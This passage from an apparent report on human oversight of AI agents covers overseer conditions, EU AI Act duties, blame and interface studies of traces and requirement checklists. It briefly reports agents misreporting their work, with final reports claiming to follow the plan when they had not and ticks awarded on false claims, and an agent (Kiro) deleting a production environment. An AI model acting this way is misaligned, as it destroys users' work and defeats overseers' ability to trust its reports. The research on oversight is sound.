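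The third condition, self-control, is that the person can decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues name exhaustion and dull work as threats to it, since someone who can't keep their mind from wandering isn't in control of what they do. Most people meet this condition when they start a session with an agent. They may no longer meet it after dozens of prompts, by which point Anthropic's testers were refusing fewer dangerous commands.

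The last condition is fitting intentions. The overseer has to want to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users. Bad intent is rare, but on this account someone who would prefer a safe result and is unwilling to make the effort is not an effective overseer either. Sterz and colleagues link role conflict only to this condition in their table of factors that help or hinder oversight. It is reasonable for a user to mainly want the task finished, but that intention is less suitable for a safety evaluator.

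Passi and Singh's conditions of knowledge, observation, control and intervention roughly correspond to causal power and epistemic access, but have no direct counterpart to self-control or fitting intentions. An interface could therefore meet all four conditions and still depend on a user who is tired or in a hurry. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that more satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely.

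Sterz and colleagues derived these conditions from philosophy, law and psychology and did not test them on overseers. They leave open how much of each is enough, and say that this depends on the context. The parent with the aquarium question probably has enough of all four to stop an unwanted purchase, but the engineer with a request to change permissions for a whole company may not have enough to make the right decision.

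### Deciding before anyone is in a hurry

A person could escape some of the conflict by answering the authoriser's question earlier. The anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues propose has this effect, though their own argument for it is that nobody can check every action of a busy agent. The overseer writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the billing request it might look like this:

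- Purpose: the colleague can read the invoices.
- Authorisation boundary: no role that can change anything.
- Considerations: give people the least access that lets them do their work, even if a broader role is quicker to set up.
- Escalation trigger: stop and ask if every available role is broader than the request.

An engineer who writes this trigger in the morning has no colleague waiting and nothing to gain from interpreting it generously. When the agent later finds that only an administrator role is available, the trigger returns the decision to the engineer, together with the reason for it.

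After each run, or each week, the overseer is meant to read what the agent did, look for patterns such as the neglected students, and revise the agenda. Baum and colleagues say the software must meet three requirements for this to work. It must accept reasons with exceptions as well as flat rules, so that the agent can make an exception to "decline requests from journalists" when the journalist is an old collaborator. It must let a person compare a long series of actions with the agenda, and providing more explanations than anyone could read would not count. It must also apply revisions promptly and reliably. Baum and colleagues judge that current agents don't seem to meet these requirements in any demanding sense. They conclude that people should put off using a high-risk agent if effective oversight of it depends on these requirements.

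This is a philosophical proposal, not backed by an experiment. Writing, inspecting and revising an agenda adds a fifth job for a person who already has four, and Baum and colleagues say the arrangement will fail in practice if someone has to do this much without support. They also warn that documents and review dates can give an impression of control when nobody reads the documents closely. The experiment with user-written permission policies gives another reason for doubt, because those policies blocked less overreach than approval of each action did. However, those users wrote their rules before a simulation of only one day, and Baum and colleagues expect a first version to have gaps that later inspection fills.

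### Who has the duty in law

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer, and the person operating the system is often neither. Under Article 14, the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or has it developed and puts it on the market, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

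Both duties cover only high-risk systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for, and the listed fields include hiring and credit scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but one that compares ticket prices would not. Setting up access to a company's bills would not usually qualify either. The parent is also outside the deployer's duties because the Act's definition of a deployer, which *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) reproduces, excludes anyone using AI for a "personal non-professional activity".

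Neither duty applies yet. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, written in March 2026, gives August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed it. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their field of use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

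Lawyers and researchers disagree about what Article 14 will require for agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that sending every action to a human reviewer satisfies the letter of the article but defeats its purpose. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), by Baum and Laux, takes the stricter view that a person who does little more than rubber-stamp outputs is in the loop but provides no meaningful oversight, and that the article requires people to "effectively" oversee the system. The stricter reading fits the text better because the article itself uses the word "effectively". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) adds that the article requires only that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present.

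Even so, giving people the ability to override an agent may be hard. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls it naive to assume, as Article 14 seems to, that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can always halt or reverse its actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reads Article 14 as requiring a fresh decision about what kind of oversight suits each situation during a run, and finds no existing software that can enforce this. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), Gardhouse and Oueslati write that the Act's drafters did not have agents in mind. They mention a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment.

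For a person with several roles, the law's clearest gap concerns motives. Sterz and colleagues match the abilities listed in Article 14 to causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but find almost nothing that corresponds to fitting intentions. An employer could therefore assign oversight to a trained person with full authority whose bonus depends on how quickly the agent finishes, and nothing in the list would mark this as a problem. Penalties may push companies towards better arrangements, as Sterz and colleagues note, but they fall on the company rather than on the person who has to choose between two duties.

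A deployer who writes detailed rules for an agent may also take on more duties than one who writes none. Under Article 25, a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing a normative agenda could count as such a modification.

In 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, which Nugteren cites in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. The framework recommends that organisations limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and equip end users to fulfil their own responsibilities. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. But it applies to agents in any field, including cases like the billing request, which the EU's oversight duties would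 probably miss.

### Blame without control

Suppose again that the engineer had approved the administrator role, and that a thief used it a month later to delete the company's servers. The log would contain the command, the time and the engineer's approval, but not the forty harmless prompts that had made approval a habit, or what the engineer thought the role meant. An investigator could easily conclude that the engineer had caused the loss.

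In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its builders. The term fits when that person had little real control over what happened. Passi and Singh apply it to people who use agents, describing them as "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm".

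Not every user who approves a harmful action is in a crumple zone. If the prompt had stated plainly that the role gave full control, and the engineer had understood this and had time to think, some blame would be fair. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. The engineer had the power to refuse, but if they could not have known what the role allowed, they were not responsible on this account, even if the log records their approval.

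Baum and colleagues reach a conclusion that looks harsher. They argue that a person who delegates to an agent must answer for any harm that their role obliged them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions when writing and revising the agenda. Kevin Baum also co-wrote the paper by Sterz and colleagues, and the two positions can be reconciled, because answering for a harm here means explaining it. The person is to blame only if they have no good justification or excuse.

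Baum and colleagues also hold the provider answerable if the overseer wrote a reasonable agenda and the software failed to follow it. In their view, both parties can be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility doesn't shrink when others share it. The argument is persuasive for a research leader with good tools and time to use them. It is weaker for someone who had only a text box and a row of "Allow" buttons, because that person hardly had the opportunity to take precautions that is supposed to justify the demand. Baum and colleagues leave aside the question of who pays compensation.

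In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive will move some of that burden towards manufacturers. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to adopt it. Courts will be able to presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though manufacturers can rebut that presumption. But the directive compensates individuals for harms such as injury or damage to private property, so it would not help a company that lost its servers, or the engineer's standing at work.

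Blame might make people more careful, and Sterz and colleagues think that having to explain oneself can improve attention. But they also think that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it, because going along with it requires no explanation. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a task in which people oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This finding concerns how people felt, not how well they oversaw the drone, but it suggests that making someone formally responsible does not make them feel responsible if their decisions make no difference.

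### What only the user knows

A good argument for giving the user all three roles is that somebody has to judge whether an agent is doing the right thing, and only the user knows what they wanted. An outside reviewer would have to guess whether the user's family prefers weekends, or whether a colleague in accounts also needs last year's invoices.

The reply is largely right about authorisation. The user defines the scope of a request, and when it is unclear, asking them is better than guessing. But users can authorise only what is within their own authority. The parent can permit any purchase with their own money, but the engineer can't give away control of the company's account, and the research leader can't waive a co-author's confidentiality.

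Only some questions of accuracy depend on what the user wants. In the aquarium study, the request left open which date's ticket price to use, so no expert could have told the participants which one was right. But whether the aquarium charges the youth price that the agent used is a matter of fact, and anyone with the right page open can judge it better than a parent without it.

The reply fails for safety, because users can know what they want without knowing what a cloud role permits or whether a file contains someone else's data. The people at risk may also have no part in the task and have their own wishes. Baum and colleagues argue that a student is entitled to demand an explanation if the agent has kept her from her supervisor. She would be entitled to one even if the agent had done exactly what the supervisor asked. A second person could take over the safety check without knowing much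 about the user's preferences, but only the user can decide what they meant.

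## Interfaces that show the agent's processing instead of what the overseer needs

Users can compare an agent's work with what they meant only if the interface shows them where the two might differ. Most interfaces instead show a trace, which lists what the agent did in order. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite Google's Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as examples. Coding agents also show a diff, which marks the lines the agent added to or removed from a file.

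### Five common displays

| Display | What it shows | A question it answers | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning panel | Text about the next step, often shortened | What reason did the model give? | Was that the real reason, and was it a good one? |
| Step list | The plan, with finished steps marked | How far has the agent got? | Did it carry out each step properly? |
| Live browser view | The page the agent has open | What is it doing now? | What did it do while nobody was watching? |
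| Citations | Links from claims to web pages | Where did this figure come from? | Which better sources did the agent never open? |
| Code diff | Added and removed lines | What changed in the files? | What will the change do, and what else should have changed? |

Suppose the agent can't find the aquarium's youth price and uses an estimate. The step list marks "find the ticket prices" as finished, and the live view shows the aquarium's own website. A citation links to the page with the correct adult price. The reasoning panel may mention the estimate, but in one line among many. A parent could look at all four and still believe the youth price came from the aquarium.

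A diff is the most exact of these displays, because it records every change. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue that it often presents changes in the wrong units for a reader. If an agent enters a lookup formula that fills 500 cells, highlighting all 500 shows every change but leaves the user to work out what the agent did. They would instead show the formula once, with an explanation, and they call this a "semantic diff". In code, a semantic diff would show the function or design decision behind a change instead of the changed lines.

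### The argument over showing the process

Passi's *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* (September 2025) argues that effective human oversight of agents is not currently feasible. It gives three reasons: there is a gap between goal, plan and execution, agents are difficult to observe, and judging their decisions depends on context. For example, a travel blog may be a good enough source for a parent who wants a rough figure but not for one who is about to pay, and a log of web addresses looks the same in both cases.

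Mitchell and colleagues draw on this paper when they write that developers build agents "to surface their own processing on their own terms". Passi and Singh likewise find that many designs start from what the system can easily make available. For example, the software already holds a list of its tool calls, so displaying it is simple, but a scrolling log does little to help a user notice that the agent has kept a made-up detail from one of the results. Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", with the display emphasising signs of failure that the user can still act on.

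Vendors have a reasonable case for showing the process. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, lists the legibility of an agent's activity as a critical practice. Users can't check steps they can't see, and a vendor can't predict which step a particular user will care about. A shorter display may also leave out the error. When participants in a Microsoft study ranked four displays by how well each would help them check an answer, Magentic-UI's full trace came first on average, although it came last for overall preference.

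Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better explanations, reasoning traces and logs would solve the problem. They agree that better tools are necessary, but reply that users rarely study every detail, that explanations can be wrong, and that reading one can anchor a user to the agent's answer. Both sides would keep the record. They disagree mostly about what users should see first, and how much a better display can achieve without changes to the overseer's job.

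Passi wrote or co-wrote all three of these critical papers and, according to Data & Society (2026), is a contract researcher at Microsoft. Most of the researchers who tested alternatives to Magentic-UI's display are also at Microsoft.

### Three ways to summarise a finished run

In the second of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to imagine returning to a task that an agent had finished. Eight had taken part in the earlier study with the aquarium question. They saw the task and the agent's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given. Magentic-UI's full trace was always available, but beside it they saw one of three summaries:

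- A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. For a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the search covered only Fridays. For a museum membership, one assumption was that the family didn't want to bring guests.

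The researchers made the summaries by hand from real GPT-4o runs. The table gives their results, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 s |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 s |

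The flowchart, which focuses most on the agent's process, did worst on wrong answers, and the specification, which focuses least on it, did best. Critics of process displays would expect this order.

However, each summary had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The flowchart may have come last only because the errors in its two wrong answers were the hardest to spot. The differences are also small, with only three judgements separating each summary from the next. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response, and they chose those tasks after running the study but before analysing the results.

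Participants also spent over two minutes longer on each task with the specification, and the extra time may itself have helped them find errors. They turned to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with citations, so some of the specification's advantage may have come from prompting people to check the full trace.

### How a sensible process hides a wrong answer

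Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and six of the twelve gave this reason at least once. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

This way of checking is understandable, because the parent doesn't know what the aquarium pass would save and so can't compare the agent's figure with the right one. It is easier to ask whether they would have taken the same steps. The agent found the price of a pass on the membership page and the ticket prices on the ticket page, then did the calculation. Most people would do the same, so the parent agrees with the method and accepts the result. But a flowchart of these steps would look the same if the agent had estimated one of the prices.

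A sensible process is weak evidence when wrong runs have one nearly as often as right runs do. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks sensible in 95 percent of the right runs and 85 percent of the wrong ones. After seeing a sensible process, the user should put the chance of a right answer at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53 percent,

which is barely higher than before. Now suppose that the display reports an estimated price, and that such estimates occur in 10 percent of right runs and 60 percent of wrong ones. The chance of a right answer then falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.60), or about 14 percent. The percentages are invented, but they show why a line about an assumption can be worth more than a complete flowchart.

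Reviewing the process does catch some errors, particularly missing steps. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had not checked whether the writer of a review had a child. Mistakes in the steps the agent did take are much harder to spot this way.

The mere presence of evidence also persuaded people. Four participants gave it as a reason for accepting a wrong answer, and one wrote that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". This reasoning fails when the error concerns a criterion the user hasn't thought of. When a claim had more than one screenshot, several people skipped some of them. Another participant objected that citations let readers check the sources the agent chose but not discover better ones.

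Hiding the agent's process entirely would leave overseers without enough context. One participant said of the specification that its "context is very torn apart", and another couldn't see how to fit it into a decision. Participants wanted a short overview they could expand for details, so the researchers attached the specification to the trace for their next study.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

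The third study had twelve new participants, again employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. Each judged eight finished runs by a GPT-5 agent, four with a copy of Magentic-UI's standard display and four with the new one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task. Unlike in the second study, the researchers rotated the tasks between the two displays so that neither had an easier set.

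The new display kept the trace and added lists of requirements and assumptions. It marked a requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the answer contradicted it, and a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information. Users could click an item to go to the relevant line of text or screenshot.

| | Standard display | New display | Effect size g (95% interval) |
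|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

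The effect size, Hedges' g, expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (new average − standard average) / standard deviation,

where J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. People rejected wrong answers 41 seconds faster with the new display, and individual times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 gives about 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. The minus sign means that the new display took less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

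The interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the time taken to reject a wrong answer, it runs from very much faster with the new display to slightly slower. The new display probably helped people find errors faster, but the study does not establish this. With 13 judgements for each display, the interval would have excluded zero only if the effect had been nearly 0.8 or more.

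The published averages also imply that participants correctly rejected the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 out of 24, or 54 percent. Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent only because participants wrongly rejected two right answers with the standard display and none with the new one. With only 24 wrong answers to judge per display, the true difference in the share caught could be nearly 30 percentage points in either direction, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement or a serious decline.

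The confidence scores are more worrying. With the standard display, people's confidence averaged 5.05 when they accepted right answers and 3.64 when they accepted wrong ones. Their doubt about the wrong answers could have prompted a second look. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be partly to blame. A requirement got a green tick whenever the agent claimed in the trace to have met it, even if the claim was false. One participant noticed that the display never showed any uncertainty about a tick. Software that compiled such a list from the agent's own account could easily make the same mistake.

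The confidence result is tentative as well. It compares only 11 wrongly accepted answers per display, and its interval starts at 0.01. The calculation also treats every judgement as independent, although some came from the same person, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Two features of the study may have hidden a benefit. Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the displays. Some said they would not make this effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify. Nine of the twelve checked calculations, for example, and participants often missed an error elsewhere in the run. If the agent correctly multiplies an estimated price by four, checking the multiplication makes the user more confident but does not test the estimate.

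### Pausing after each step of a spreadsheet

Sabouri and colleagues built Pista, a spreadsheet agent that runs as a Microsoft Excel add-in and lets users check its work while it is under way. They first built a simpler prototype that paused after each step and let the user correct it. Eight people used the prototype to work out restocking orders for a food warehouse. All eight found it useful to correct a single step, but five hesitated because they couldn't predict what a correction would change later. Four said the prototype highlighted the changed cells without showing the calculation behind them. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what they should question.

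Pista pauses when the agent changes data or a formula, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations so the user doesn't have to review each one. At every pause it shows an explanation, the formula, and the cells the formula reads and changes. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, Pista regenerates them and keeps the old version for comparison. Before the run, it lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values.

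Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, then did one financial task with Pista and another with a basic version of the same agent. The basic version changed the spreadsheet directly and summarised what it had done. Each task had five scored parts.

Participants completed 53 percent of the parts with Pista (about 2.7 parts) and 50 percent with the basic version (2.5). According to the paper's abstract, taking part in the agent's work influenced task outcomes, but a difference this small doesn't support that claim. Participants also identified slightly more problems per session with Pista (2.1) than with the basic version (1.8). These counts include problems that the software pointed out, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference.

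Pista had a clearer effect on how well people understood the work. Afterwards, participants explained what the agent had done and why, and two researchers counted the procedures, mechanisms, formulas, errors and specific details in each explanation. The average was 4.4 with Pista and 2.9 with the basic version (p = 0.015). Better understanding matters to someone who has to defend a spreadsheet to a manager, even if the spreadsheet is no more accurate.

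Corrections also took less typing. Prompts that edited a single step averaged 13 words, compared with 28 for prompts to the basic version, because users didn't have to describe the whole task again. Users also sent fewer prompts with Pista than with the basic version, which averaged 4.00, although the paper gives Pista's average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another.

Participants trusted Pista more, which Sabouri and colleagues present as progress towards calibrated trust. But the study did not measure whether participants trusted right results more than wrong ones, as calibrated trust requires. One participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking Pista's work. Because success rates were nearly equal, this looks more like the misplaced confidence in Microsoft's third study than like better judgement.

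Both redesigns made part of the overseer's work easier and increased people's confidence or trust, but neither clearly improved the final result. Microsoft's display reduced the time people spent looking for errors in finished answers, and Pista made the steps easier to explain and correct. Both experiments tested several features together, so we can't tell which ones helped or whether any did harm. With Pista, nearly everyone switched between versions of the steps, but only six of the sixteen participants opened the display of formulas and data ranges.

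### What an overseer needs to see

A useful test for an item on an oversight display is whether it could change what the overseer does next. A list of twenty finished steps rarely changes that, because the overseer would respond the same way whether the agent had done them well or badly. Five kinds of information pass this test.

| What the overseer needs to know | Example from the aquarium task | What they can do about it | Has anyone tested it? |
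|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The agent treated the family as non-residents | Correct the assumption and recalculate | Yes, but only together with requirements |
| Unmet requirements | The total covers three visits instead of four | Reject the answer or run the task again | Yes, but only together with assumptions |
| What the agent looked for and didn't find | No youth price for the chosen date | Look elsewhere or ask the aquarium | Partly |
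| Changes from the approved plan | A travel blog replaced the aquarium's website | Accept the change or send the agent back | No |
| Effects that nobody can undo | The agent bought a non-refundable pass | Stop it in time, or deal with the result | Not as part of such a display |

"Tested" here means that researchers showed users the item and measured their judgements, not that it worked. The controlled comparison found no increase in the number of errors people caught.

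The list of assumptions has the most support from users. Six participants in the second study praised it, and two used it to find errors. Participants in the third study relied heavily on the requirements but expected assumptions to be more useful in daily life than they had been in the study, probably because they were judging somebody else's questions. For example, the assumption that a family doesn't want to bring guests matters more to a parent who was planning to bring a grandmother.

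Half of the participants in the second study also wanted more help understanding when and why information was missing. One ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two summaries made the results seem more certain than the run justified. The yellow question mark in the third study met part of this need, but it did not cover sources the agent never opened, which several participants worried about.

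The only evidence for showing overseers changes to the plan is that three participants in the first study asked to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the previous one. Pista lets users compare versions after they correct a step, but not after the agent departs from the plan by itself. Nobody has tested whether people catch more errors when the agent's own departures are listed separately.

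Irreversible effects belong on the display because running the task again doesn't remove them. Magentic-UI asks the user to approve such actions beforehand, but by the end of a long run the user may have forgotten the action, or may have been wrong to approve it. The final reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied mentioned so few of the agents' actions that they could easily have omitted a deleted folder. A separate list would at least show the user what needs repair or whom to warn.

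Someone who knows the subject still has to fill in these categories. Ryo, the scientist who checked agents' work on fruit flies, wanted to know how an agent had decided that a leg was on the ground. He preferred a simple cutoff, drawn as a line on the graph of the leg's speed, to a trained classifier. He accepted that the classifier could be just as valid, but he could see the cutoff and judge whether it suited the data. Passi and Singh therefore recommend choosing cues according to the field, the task and the person using the agent.

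The design that comes closest to an overseer's list is still untested. Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, describes an interface for several agents that shows the user's goals first and hides the individual steps until the user wants to inspect them. Software checks each goal against conditions that it derived from the request, and flags conflicts, such as a flight that clashes with an evening show. It also calculates a satisfaction score:

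S = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + λ × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints).

Hard constraints are conditions the result must meet, soft constraints are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. Suppose a trip has four hard constraints and two soft ones, and λ is 0.5. A plan that meets every hard constraint but neither preference scores 1.00. A plan that breaks one hard constraint but meets both preferences scores 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25. The worse plan scores higher, so the score alone would mislead an overseer. Zhou also has the software report whether each goal has been achieved, and that result should be more prominent. Hiding the steps behind an achieved goal is also risky, because the agent that copied one fly's data for the whole group still produced an acceptable final figure.

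In both Microsoft studies, the researchers wrote the list of requirements and assumptions by hand, and they suggest that separate automated judges could do this in a finished product. If a model compiled the list, it could omit an estimate, as it can in a final summary, and a short list would then look reassuring. For this reason, two participants in the third study were suspicious of lists with few or no assumptions.

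Ordinary software could produce some of the list without a model. The harness records every tool call, so the software could list the websites the agent opened, the files it deleted and the payments it made, and compare the websites with any named in the approved plan. Changes from the plan and irreversible effects, which are the least tested items, may therefore be the easiest to report reliably. But a command such as "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the program did, so the software would also have to record changes to the files.

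## Shortcuts, attention and skill over long use

Most experiments on plans, prompts and displays lasted about an hour. People who use agents every day develop routines for what to check and what to skip, and a better display helps only if it fits those routines.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Shipi Dhanorkar, Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and thirteen had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because developers at other companies were often reluctant to talk about confidential work. The researchers deliberately chose heavy users and expect less experienced people to have more trouble.

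Each of the four kinds of oversight in the study (setting limits, planning, watching and reviewing) had its own difficulties. To set limits, some developers wrote standing instructions for the agent or listed things it must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did. One used an agent that another team had installed, and assumed that team had also chosen the model.

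Developers struggled to judge how much to spell out when planning with an agent. One described a program for a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may write code for exactly that trip, whereas an experienced programmer would see that the code also needs a setting for how long to stop. Developers tried to avoid such problems by dividing the work into small pieces they could test separately.

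Developers also had little reason to watch an agent work on a small task. On production software, agents typically finished a task in a few dozen seconds to a minute. Developers noticed trouble mostly from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Reviewing finished code was hard because the developers hadn't written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change something as small as a font size. When an agent fixed a bug, developers felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

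How much developers checked depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

### Four shortcuts and when they fail

Developers used four shortcuts to make reviewing manageable. Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether these were risky habits or ways of coping, then decided that they were imperfect but necessary. The interviews don't show how many mistakes each shortcut let through, so deciding when one is safe requires other evidence.

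The first shortcut is to assume that the agent followed its plan. One developer looked at the plan and the result and said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." This is a sensible way to check whether the agent chose the right approach, especially on a small task that leaves little room to depart from the plan. It fails when the agent does depart from the plan, and the final report may not reveal this, since the reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied tended to follow the plan more when the agent had not.

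Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. A test runs the code on an input and compares the output with the expected answer. Suppose an agent writes a ticket calculator for an aquarium where the youth price starts at age four, but the code lets four-year-olds in free. Tests for a two-year-old, a five-year-old and an adult will pass. A test for a four-year-old would catch the mistake if its author took the expected price from the aquarium's rules. But if the agent wrote that test from the same misunderstanding, its expected answer would be a free ticket, and it would pass too.

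Relying on tests is sensible when someone who knows the requirements has checked what the tests cover and the developer has seen them run. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were guaranteed to be good, but he wanted people to take full responsibility for those tests. Even then, tests wouldn't reveal a security hole or a deleted file that nobody had thought to test for.

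As a third shortcut, developers skimmed function names, summaries of changes and the agent's stated reasons. Skimming can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it often misses a wrong number inside a function that looks normal. One developer checked that the agent's actions matched its reasoning. This check finds inconsistencies but misses actions that follow from a wrong assumption.

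Finally, developers trusted agents more when working in areas they didn't know. One released a feature in the programming language Go, which he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and said they "looked legit". Trusting the agent this way may be reasonable when a mistake would do little harm and show up quickly. Otherwise it is the riskiest of the four shortcuts, because people are worst at checking work in areas they don't know.

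Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. How much agreement is worth depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, an answer they agree on is right in

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94 percent of cases.

If two agents always make the same mistakes, they always agree, but their answer is still right only 80 percent of the time. Agents that read the same misleading web page are closer to this case than to making independent mistakes.

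### Leaving a run and coming back

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use a coding agent. The engineers engaged closely with the plan but much less once the agent started work, and afterwards none could say how many functions the finished script had. The study suggests a pattern, but with only four participants and one small task it cannot show how common that pattern is.

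Two of those engineers looked away from the laptop while the agent worked. Pu and colleagues studied such pauses, which they call micro-waits and which are too long to watch but too short for other serious work. The twelve daily users they interviewed couldn't predict how long a run would take. One said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Eleven switched to another work task during such waits, and seven used their phones or social media. One person stayed at the screen to watch for the end of a run but still often missed it.

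An agent's task, unlike a half-written letter, can change while the user is away. Suppose a parent asks an agent to buy an aquarium pass and then answers some email. The agent opens the membership page, rules out the cheaper Dual Plus pass because it allows two adults only one child guest, and misreads which child needs a place. When the parent returns, a prompt asks them to approve the Family pass. The prompt shows what the agent is about to do, but not that it considered another pass or why it rejected that pass. To regain situation awareness, the parent would have to read back through the trace while the agent waits for an answer.

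Pu and colleagues then measured what people did while they waited. Sixteen people at a large technology company each did two tasks, either building small web tools or making short videos with AI. They did one task with the normal interface and the other with Sidecar, a side chat that reads the agent's run as it happens and points out decisions the agent has made without asking. The typical wait was about 75 seconds in both conditions.

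| | Normal interface | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time spent on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Attention felt fragmented (median, 1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

With the normal interface, people left the tab in almost half the waits, even though a typical wait lasted little more than a minute. The logs didn't record when someone kept the tab open and picked up a phone, so people were probably distracted more than the logs show. Some participants also kept checking whether the agent had finished or needed them, and one said, "your vigilance is everywhere."

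Sidecar kept people near the run, and six participants said it helped them notice unwanted decisions before the agent finished. But the experiment didn't test what people knew about the run when they came back, or count the errors they missed. Many participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code. The researchers compared their own tool with no tool, in a single session, and five participants said they were interested partly because it was new. The study is good evidence that people leave during short waits, but weaker evidence that Sidecar improves oversight.

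Longer runs will probably make it harder for people to return to an agent's work after time away. Anthropic promotes automatic approval in Claude Code partly because it makes leaving models running for hours more practical. Few people will watch for that long, so most will have to reconstruct what happened from the trace or a summary.

### The ironies of automation

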